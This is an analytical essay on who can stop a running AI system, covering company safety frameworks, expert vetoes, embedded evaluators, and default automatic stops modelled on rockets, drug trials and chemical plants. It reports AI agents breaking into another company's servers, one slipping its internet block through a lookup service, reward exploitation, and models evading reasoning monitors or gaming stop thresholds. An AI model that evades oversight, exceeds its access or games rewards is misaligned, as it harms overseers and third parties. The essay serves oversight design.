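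OpenAI came close to applying the rule on development in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. Perez notes that development continued. This may well have been proportionate, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had found a Critical capability or only failed to rule one out. A company that must halt development when it concludes that a model is Critical has a strong reason to put off that conclusion.

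Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy. They approve each risk report and any resulting development or deployment plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors.

The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if an argument about marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The argument is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the condition more loosely, as a decision partly based on this argument. The difference matters because Anthropic does not say who decides how large a role the argument plays. If the two executives do, they have some control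 over whether the board gets a vote.

The board was in a slightly stronger position before the rewrite. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also left the decision to the two executives, but they had to share their reasoning with the board and the trust "before moving forward" with a model that needed stronger safeguards. They now share it promptly after approving the report. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

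Google DeepMind is the least specific about who decides. In February 2025 it named several internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve its response when a model approached a dangerous capability. Under its April 2026 framework, it withholds a model if the risk is unacceptable, and it describes this as a judgement made before deployment.

| Company | Who decides on a release | What the framework provides for a system already running |
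|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, on advice; a board committee can halt the release | Halt to development at the Critical level; containment |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases | Review every three to six months of whether to continue; freedom to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, in the 2025 version | No procedure |

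Perez claims that no leading developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. He is right about all three current documents if he means an emergency procedure that specifies who acts and when, but the claim is too broad in other respects.

Anthropic used to have something close to a shutdown procedure. In the 2025 version of its safety policy, it promised to replace a model with a less capable one if it could not make the model safe enough with interim measures. It also promised to prepare for restricting access "in safety emergencies" and to hold exercises. The July 2026 version contains none of these promises.

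Second, Anthropic's regular risk reports cover whether to continue deploying its models, so the chief executive and the officer could decide to withdraw a model. The company clarified in April 2026 that it is free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The two executives therefore have the authority to stop a model but no duty to do so. The reviews are also months apart, which is too infrequent to help in an emergency.

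Third, OpenAI's rule on development would halt a training run, which is also a running system. But the rule depends on the model's capabilities, not its behavior, so agents that attacked another company would not trigger it unless OpenAI also judged the model to be Critical.

The companies also stop work in situations that their frameworks do not mention. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms is one example. In February 2026, Anthropic undid part of a model's training after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It disclosed both delays only in August, as Perez notes. These cases suggest that companies do sometimes interrupt profitable work. They also show why written rules matter, because outsiders who hear of a stop months later cannot tell how many others the company considered and rejected.

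### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, weighted them, and scored each company on every one, giving quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

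They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion from any of the twelve.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap is in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. This is somewhat encouraging, because companies could close much of the gap by copying each other. They can name the person who can halt a model without the new research that measuring the risk from a new kind of AI may require.

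Few of the twelve companies have even named a person responsible for risk. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The rules on when to go ahead and when to stop were also vague. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an employee who wanted to escalate a concern could not tell from such a document whose decision she needed.

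The scores measure what companies have made public. A company would score zero for a clear rule that it has not published, and it could score well for a commitment that it ignores, since the researchers assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were. Scoring also involves judgement, though readers can check the reasons given. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its 34 percent applies to an older version.

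Still, the vagueness probably extends to practice, since OpenAI's staff seem to have been unsure before the July break-in who could pause an activity. The law may even encourage vagueness, because a promise to consider something is difficult to violate. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework.

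### What a board can settle beforehand

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement calls for each company to have four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez reports that it contains nothing about halting an AI system.

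A company could therefore comply by having a committee that meets every quarter and has no power to stop anything. OpenAI's board had a safety committee long before the accord, and that committee played no visible part in stopping the agents in July. This is not necessarily the members' fault, since directors have other jobs and nobody should expect them to read network alerts on a Sunday.

Executives and boards can be more useful before anything goes wrong. In IDM's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia proposes that they approve a statement of authority for each AI agent. It would set out which kinds of decision the agent may make, its operating limits, when staff must escalate a problem and which decisions remain with people. This would let directors consider in advance, when they have time, who depends on the agent and how much harm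 a mistake could do.

A large company may run hundreds of AI systems, so its board could realistically approve such statements only for the riskiest ones and leave the rest to executives. Popovski's proposal is also mainly about prevention, and he regards a kill switch as a last resort. To help someone who has to stop an agent, the statement would have to name who may do so without asking permission. It should also specify how long the stop can last before an executive has to take responsibility for it, and that the agent stays stopped if no executive responds.

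## Giving expert reviewers a veto

Operators see a danger first but may misread it, and executives lose revenue when they stop a system. Expert reviewers are supposed to avoid both problems, because they know enough to interpret a warning and gain nothing from keeping the system running. Their authority depends on this knowledge and independence, not on their rank or how closely they work with the system.

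Organisations often promise expert review without giving the experts much power. Experts who can only advise have no veto, because someone else decides whether to follow their recommendation to stop. Experts who can delay may hold the system until a person with more authority has dealt with their objection, but this is a weak veto if a manager can lift the delay within minutes. Experts with stop authority can keep the system off even if everyone who runs it disagrees.

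### Rockets, drug trials and reactors

Other fields have used expert reviewers for decades, with very different powers.

| | Power | Who appoints them | What they see | How fast they act | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer | Stop | The range that hosts the launch | The rocket's track and where its wreckage would fall | Seconds | In practice nobody, once the rocket is flying |
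| Controller in a launch poll | Delay | The organisation running the launch | Live data on one system | Seconds | Launch managers, who can waive the rule behind the objection |
| Trial monitoring committee | Advise | Usually the trial's sponsor | Results for each treatment group, which the sponsor normally doesn't see | At meetings that may be months apart | The sponsor |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission panel | Advise | The agency's managers; the objector can suggest a member | The objector's written case and the agency's files | Months | The senior manager who receives its report |

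The range safety officer watches a rocket's path and a running prediction of where the pieces would land. If the rocket looks likely to cross a limit that engineers set before the launch, the officer sends a radio command that sets off explosives on board. On 22 July 1962, an officer at Cape Canaveral destroyed Mariner 1, a NASA probe bound for Venus, less than five minutes into its flight because it had veered off course. The officer works for the range, not the rocket's owner, and so doesn't bear the loss of the mission. Range safety officers later had the same power over the space shuttle, with astronauts on board.

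Such a drastic power is tolerable because the officer has to judge only whether the rocket could hit people, not why it has gone wrong or whether the mission is worth the risk. For most kinds of AI misbehaviour, nobody has defined a comparable threshold. The nearest equivalent is the boundary of a sealed test environment, which an agent either has crossed or hasn't.

In a launch poll, the launch director asks the controller of each system whether it is ready. One "no-go" holds the countdown, and as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, nobody has to win the argument. A majority vote would make no sense here, because each controller sees something that the others don't. In the earlier example, the silence of four people was good evidence that the fifth was mistaken, because all five had looked at the same AI system. But if the engine controller sees the pressure falling, the silence of the person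 watching the weather isn't evidence that she is mistaken, because that person can't see the pressure.

A poll also takes place before the dangerous step, when the rocket is still on the ground and waiting is usually safe. An AI company could hold one before it starts a training run or gives an agent access to the internet. A poll would be much less useful once the agent had broken into another company's servers.

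The committee that monitors a clinical trial has much of the real authority over whether the trial continues, even though the sponsor formally decides. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance on these committees describes a group that reviews the accumulating results and advises the sponsor whether to continue. The committee can see which treatment is doing better, while the sponsor usually can't, because knowing could bias how it runs the trial. A sponsor that rejected the committee's advice would therefore be overruling people who had seen evidence the sponsor hadn't.

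The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, gave about 8,500 women a combination of two hormones and a similar number a placebo. On 31 May 2002 its monitoring board recommended ending the treatment because breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance and the overall harm exceeded the benefit. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sponsored the trial, agreed and announced the decision on 9 July. The treatment was causing about 19 extra serious events a year for every 10,000 women, so the 39 days in between may have led to one or two (8,500 × 39/365 × 19/10,000 is about 1.7). That much harm was tolerable for the sake of a careful decision. A similar delay could be far more harmful with an AI system, since OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's secrets in a single afternoon.

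Repeated reviews can also cause needless stops. If a committee checks a harmless treatment five times as the data accumulate, each time with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Committees therefore tend to demand stronger evidence at early checks. An AI company that repeats its safety tests every week and stops at the first bad result also becomes more likely to stop needlessly as the tests add up.

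The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for employees who disagree with it on a technical matter. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that three people review the case, ideally experts from outside the objector's chain of command, and that the objector can remain anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them. She recommends something similar for AI because the procedure requires the organisation to resolve disagreements, while many dissent channels only record them.

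This process is far too slow for an emergency, though. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed his objection. The plant kept operating in the meantime. The panel may well have been right, but if Peck had been right, his objection would not have protected anyone during that year.

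### The engineers who objected to Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger had a launch poll and a range safety officer, but neither helped the engineers who foresaw the accident. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA by telephone that the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far colder. According to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident, one NASA manager was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

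Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, but the company's managers decided how to use it. They asked for a break in the call, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The range safety officer destroyed the two loose boosters 37 seconds later. The most senior launch officials testified that nobody had told them about the engineers' objection.

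The engineers probably should have had the veto themselves, but their evidence looked weaker that night than it does in hindsight. Seals had also been damaged on a flight in warm weather, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept such damage as normal. A panel of neutral experts might have looked at the same charts and approved the launch.

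The burden of proof mattered as much as who had the final say. The engineers felt that NASA was asking them to prove the launch was unsafe, when it would normally have asked them to prove it was safe. Their charts were too inconclusive to prove either, but would have justified holding the launch if doubt had been a sufficient reason.

Hastings-Woodhouse would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. In her plan for a government AI project, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before they trained a model, used it internally or gave it new permissions. A board of technical experts would then have to approve the step by a supermajority. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members could block it. She admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she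 expects pauses. The rule is sensible for the few steps that are hard to reverse, but a company that applied it to every minor change would get little done.

### Authority that moves on an aircraft carrier

The US Navy lets knowledge override rank without convening any experts. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts report field studies of aircraft carriers, which have a steep formal hierarchy. They found that during fast flight operations, decisions moved to the people with the relevant knowledge, even if they were junior. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had a duty to suspend flight operations if he saw a danger, without first asking a superior. Others might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they did not punish him for being wrong.

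These sailors belong to the crew, so they aren't independent reviewers, but the carriers are still some evidence that a hierarchy can tolerate such authority. An AI company could likewise let its best expert on deceptive models decide whether to shut down a model that seems to be deceiving its testers, then return to its normal chain of command.

Critics doubt that other organisations can easily copy this. Carrier crews train constantly for an operation that the Navy has repeated for decades, and the Navy pays for several people to watch the same thing. In peacetime, a pilot who cannot land can usually circle or go elsewhere, so a needless stop does fairly little harm. The researchers also chose organisations with good safety records, which makes it hard to tell whether the practices caused the safety. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a history of close calls in the American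 nuclear arsenal, which also had an excellent record.

A sailor knows what a dangerous landing looks like because the Navy has seen thousands of them. The equivalent knowledge about AI may not exist yet, and a veto for expert reviewers is less helpful if they don't know much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test settings.

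### What embedded evaluators can do

AI companies have plenty of experts on their safety teams, but their safety committees mostly advise executives, who can usually fire those experts. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The firings may have been justified, but they could discourage other staff from talking to outside investigators.

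In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

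| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, after narrow redactions that it may criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
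| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, except results about models used only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not yet clear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

All of these powers only let reviewers look and report. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything, and the terms announced since then do not seem to have changed that. A private contract might go further, but either company would probably have mentioned giving an outsider the power to halt its training runs, since both want credit for inviting scrutiny.

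Goodfire comes closest to reviewing a system while someone could still stop it, because it will monitor training runs, but it would have to persuade OpenAI's researchers to act. The other assessments are better suited to checking whether OpenAI's tests and safeguards work. That could prevent an emergency, but it won't stop one that has already begun.

Advice can still make it harder for a company to carry on. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised, among other things, Anthropic's use of a staff survey to judge how much its models were speeding up research. Investors, customers and lawmakers can read such a review. The company may change course to avoid embarrassment, or it may disagree and continue.

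Publication puts pressure on companies only if evaluators can publish what matters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. The final terms give evaluators more freedom than those early demands would have. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

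OpenAI's conditions are tighter in other ways. Apollo may not publish what it learns only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it, though it can report that OpenAI refused. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. An employee with doubts about a running system would still have good reason to keep quiet.

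### From evaluator to supervisor

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank does not choose whether to pay its examiners, and that the regulators behind them can do more than write reports. A regulator can move from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows these steps in advance.

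They propose a supervisor with similar powers inside each AI company. A fund with contributions from all the companies would pay for the team, and the person who held the stop authority would not report to the chief executive. Concerns would go to a named manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop the company from doing any of these things:

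- starting a training run above a stated size
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox

The companies could agree to this by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the example of New York's banks, which let their clearing house inspect, suspend and expel them before the Federal Reserve existed, although no law required it. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have some stake in the idea. The list of actions is still sensible, because the first two occur when waiting is possible. The third might need an answer within minutes, and escalating it through the board would be too slow unless the supervisor could act first and explain afterwards.

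### When experts are wrong, dependent or late

When experts disagree, someone has to decide between them. In a second part of the Women's Health Initiative, women took one hormone alone, and the monitoring board could not agree on whether to end it. The NIH stopped the treatment in February 2004 because it raised the risk of stroke without protecting the heart. The treatment might have continued if the board alone had held the authority to stop it. Letting any one expert stop an AI system avoids this problem, but it leaves the decision to the most pessimistic expert. A reasonable compromise is to let one expert order a short pause, which a majority must then confirm.

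Experts can also become too dependent on the organisation they are checking. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams.

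A pooled fund would reduce this dependence, but the evaluators would still need the company's help to understand what they saw, and many of them will have worked at such a company or hope to. Independent experts may also be reluctant to use their power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They would therefore require a supervisor to record and justify decisions to leave a system running as well as decisions to stop it.

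How long an organisation should wait for an expert depends on how much better the expert is than the operator at recognising danger. Suppose, again as a fictional example, that each danger causes harm at a constant rate for two hours, and ignore the harm from needless stops. An operator who recognises 60 percent of dangers and acts at once prevents 60 percent of the harm. An expert who recognises 90 percent but takes t minutes to decide prevents 90 × (1 − t/120) percent. The expert prevents more harm than the operator only if she decides in less than 40 minutes.

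Few outside experts could decide that fast at present. The METR and Redwood team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A range safety officer can decide quickly because she is already at her screen when the rocket takes off. An AI company that wanted experts to be able to stop a system within minutes would need a reviewer on duty around the clock, with live data. Otherwise an operator would have to pause the system first and let the expert decide how long the pause lasts.

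The last objection is that experts lose nothing when a system is stopped. That is partly why they are used, since an executive who does stand to lose tends to wait too long. But a reviewer who suffers only for missed stops will stop systems too readily. If a missed stop is again 99 times as harmful as a needless one, a reviewer who counts only a tenth of the harm from a needless stop will act when the probability of danger reaches 0.1/(99 + 0.1), or about 0.1 percent, instead of 1 percent. She might halt a service that hospitals depend on over a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is dangerous.

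Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit this with a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and by giving the company a right to a fast appeal. They concede that a company facing a stop to years of work might withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. They also suggest that the power to stop training and releases should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed the contract, so that the first to accept a supervisor doesn't fall behind.

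## Automatic stops, and who may cancel them or restart the system

Even a reviewer on duty around the clock can miss an alert or hesitate. A default stop takes effect unless a person cancels it within a set time. Toyota's andon cord works like this, since a team leader who fixes the fault in time can cancel the stop. A person still judges whether the system may carry on, but it stops if she doesn't respond or can't decide in time.

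### Cancelling a stop instead of ordering one

Suppose a monitor pages an engineer whenever it flags an agent, and she misses one page in five. When she answers, she recognises a real danger 60 percent of the time and mistakes a false alarm for danger 2 percent of the time, like the five watchers in the earlier example. If the agent stops only on her order, it stops in 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, of real dangers. If it stops by default unless she cancels, it keeps running only when she answers and wrongly cancels, which happens in 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent, of real dangers. It stops in the other 68 percent.

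Her employer could also require her to be certain that an alarm is false before she cancels the stop. Suppose she is then wrongly certain that one real danger in ten is a false alarm, but can be certain about only half of the actual false alarms.

| Rule | Real dangers stopped | False alarms that end in a stop |
|---|---|---|
| She must order the stop | 48% | 1.6% |
| The agent stops unless she thinks the alarm is false | 68% | 22% |
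| The agent stops unless she is certain the alarm is false | 92% | 60% |

Nearly all of the 22 percent comes from pages she missed. If a backup engineer received those pages and missed one in five, the figure would fall to about 6 percent. But the share of real dangers stopped would also fall, from 68 to 62 percent, because someone would more often be there to cancel a stop wrongly.

A default stop also turns people's reluctance to take responsibility into an advantage. The Chevron workers who didn't want the blame for stopping the job left the unit running. Under a default stop, the unit would have shut down if they had done nothing. If nearly every alarm is false, though, engineers will learn to cancel stops without investigating, much as pilots learn to continue unstable approaches. Making them sign a written reason for each cancellation would help a little and give someone else a record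 to check.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's procedure, set out on 18 August 2026, starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which use increasing computing power to examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

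An agent could therefore run for about an hour after the monitor first detected it without anyone breaking the rule. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It covers all tool use by Astra, which is more dangerous. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

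The rule resembles a default stop because doubt favours pausing, but someone still has to carry out the pause. If all three teams missed the page, the agent would keep running. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it was working on a way to automatically end an evaluation if nobody answered within a short time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal.

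| In force in late August 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|
| Round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts | Ending an evaluation if nobody answers the page |
| Staff may end the experiment, and should pause it if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues |
| AI monitoring of the riskiest research work | Severity levels, with a set response to each |
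| | Clearer rules on who may pause, end or restart a run |

OpenAI doesn't say whether one team may dismiss an alarm or all three must agree. If each team independently has a 40 percent chance of mistaking a real danger for a false alarm, the alarm would be wrongly dismissed 78 percent of the time if any one team could dismiss it, but only 6 percent of the time if all three had to agree.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, without access to the live internet. It found that the service that looks up web addresses could still reach the internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI reported that the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person was looking at it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses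 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped.

If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, the pause came about two hours late. Little harm followed, since the agent seems to have only sent the chatbot a test question about the capital of France and 18 other questions. The detection had worked, so the delay came entirely from what happened afterwards. Staff who expect software to stop a run may no longer think of stopping it as their job. An automatic stop therefore needs a second alarm that goes off when the stop fails and alerts someone who knows she must then stop the run by hand.

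For customers, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's programming tool, and may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If a developer has connected the model to other software, the task simply stops. The user can judge well whether the agent has misunderstood her instructions, but she is a poor judge of whether it should be allowed to enter someone else's computer, because she wants the task finished and someone else would suffer the harm.

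### Ten million dollars a minute

Thirty minutes can be far too long to leave a malfunctioning system running. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the events in an order issued in October 2013.

A technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges. On the eighth, old code started running again. It kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it once it had bought or sold enough no longer worked. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

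Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed it in about a second.

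Staff then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute, so allowing 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm would have cost about $300 million. The time allowed for cancelling a default stop must be shorter than the time the harm takes to become serious. If that leaves no time for a person to think, the system should stop first and people should review the situation afterwards. A limit like Knight's suits this well because a broker usually knows in advance which positions it would never accept.

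### Chemical plants and stock exchanges

Chemical plants have automatic shutdowns of this kind. The ordinary control system keeps the process within its normal range, and an alarm alerts an operator to step in if it drifts. If the process still reaches a dangerous limit, a separate safety system shuts it down without human approval. This system normally has its own sensors, computer and valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't disable it too. The international standard for such systems, IEC 61511, normally requires the process to stay shut down until someone resets it.

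Engineers often install three sensors and let any two of them trigger the shutdown. Suppose each sensor misses 5 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of safe periods, independently of the others. The three-sensor system will then miss about 0.7 percent of dangers and shut down in about 0.1 percent of safe periods. As with people who share one monitor, the gain shrinks if the sensors tend to fail together.

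Stock exchanges treat restarting differently. In the United States, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, unless the fall happens late in the day. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. The rule halted the market four times in March 2020, and each time trading resumed without anyone having to show that prices had settled.

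| | What triggers the stop | Who can cancel it beforehand | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August rule | An AI monitor's alarm, if staff can't show it is false | The paged teams | A decision by people OpenAI hasn't named |
| Chemical plant | Often two of three sensors | Nobody, unless staff have bypassed the system | A reset |
| US stock market | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 percent | Nobody | The end of the 15 minutes, or the next trading day |

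An automatic restart makes sense for a market because the halt does harm, for instance to an investor who urgently needs to sell, and because a pause may be enough to calm people down. A 15-minute pause won't make an agent safe if it has been breaking into servers, so its stop should last until someone ends it, as in a chemical plant.

Automatic limits can also change the behaviour they are meant to control. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 percent and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7 percent. On 7 January trading lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could prevent them. An AI agent with information about its limits might similarly rush to finish a task before a stop, or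 stay just below the level that triggers one.

### Who may change the threshold

Thresholds can go out of date even if nobody changes them. American stock exchanges first set their trading halts in points of the Dow Jones index, starting at 250 points, which was about 12 percent of the index when the rule began in 1988. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points, but shares had risen so much that this was less than 5 percent. One day that month, trading ended early after a fall that wouldn't have caused even a short halt under today's rule. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. A limit on how many requests an AI agent may send can go out of date just as quickly, so someone has to be responsible for reviewing it.

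It's more dangerous if the system, or someone attacking it, can change the threshold. In 2017, malicious software known as Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key that could have prevented reprogramming, but according to their manufacturer, Schneider Electric, the key had been left in the position that allows it. The attackers made a mistake, and the plant shut down safely. An AI company can get similar protection by keeping the thresholds on machines that the monitored agents cannot reach.

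OpenAI says it is developing severity levels, but it doesn't say who will set them or who may relax them. Loosening a threshold has the same effect as restarting every future run that the old threshold would have stopped, so it should need the same approval as a restart. Tightening one could need much less approval, since the worst result is some needless stops until a colleague reverses the change.

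The monitor is often an AI system, because people can read only a small fraction of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people at AI companies review less than 0.01 percent of their own agents' activity. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If every flag caused a stop, Anthropic would have about 600 stops an hour. An automatic stop therefore needs a much stricter trigger than a flag does, and will miss some dangers that a flag would have caught.

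Automatic flags already miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. A single run would therefore catch between 20 and 50 percent of the attacks, and repeating the run would help only with the 12 that the monitor caught some of the time. The attacks were specially designed, so the monitor may do better on ordinary misbehaviour.

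A monitored model may also learn to deceive the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models like Astra could evade the software that reads their reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told them to try. This is a good reason to add triggers that don't depend on interpreting an agent's reasoning, such as a device that cuts off a test environment whenever data leave it for an unapproved address. The device would miss many kinds of danger, but misleading reasoning wouldn't stop it from working.

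Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions about whether to go ahead, but expect companies to begin delegating them to AI agents, including decisions to weaken the oversight of other agents. A company that delegated those oversight decisions would have AI systems deciding when other AI systems must stop. A company could reasonably let an AI monitor stop a run by itself, since people can undo a needless stop, but let only people relax the monitor or restart the run.

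### Why restarting needs more evidence than stopping

In the example of five people watching a system, one person's alarm raises the chance of danger from 1 percent to 23 percent if nobody else has looked. If a missed stop is 99 times as harmful as a needless one, the system should restart only once the chance is back below 1 percent. If one equally skilled colleague looks and sees nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 11 percent. For a passed test alone to justify restarting, the test would have to catch at least 29 out of 30 dangerous systems, even if it never flagged a safe one.

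There is usually more time to decide on a restart than on a stop. An operator may have minutes to stop an agent, but once it has stopped, people can investigate what went wrong, which may take skills she doesn't have. The person who stopped it may also be embarrassed by a false alarm, and the person whose project is on hold wants it running again, so neither should decide alone whether to restart it.

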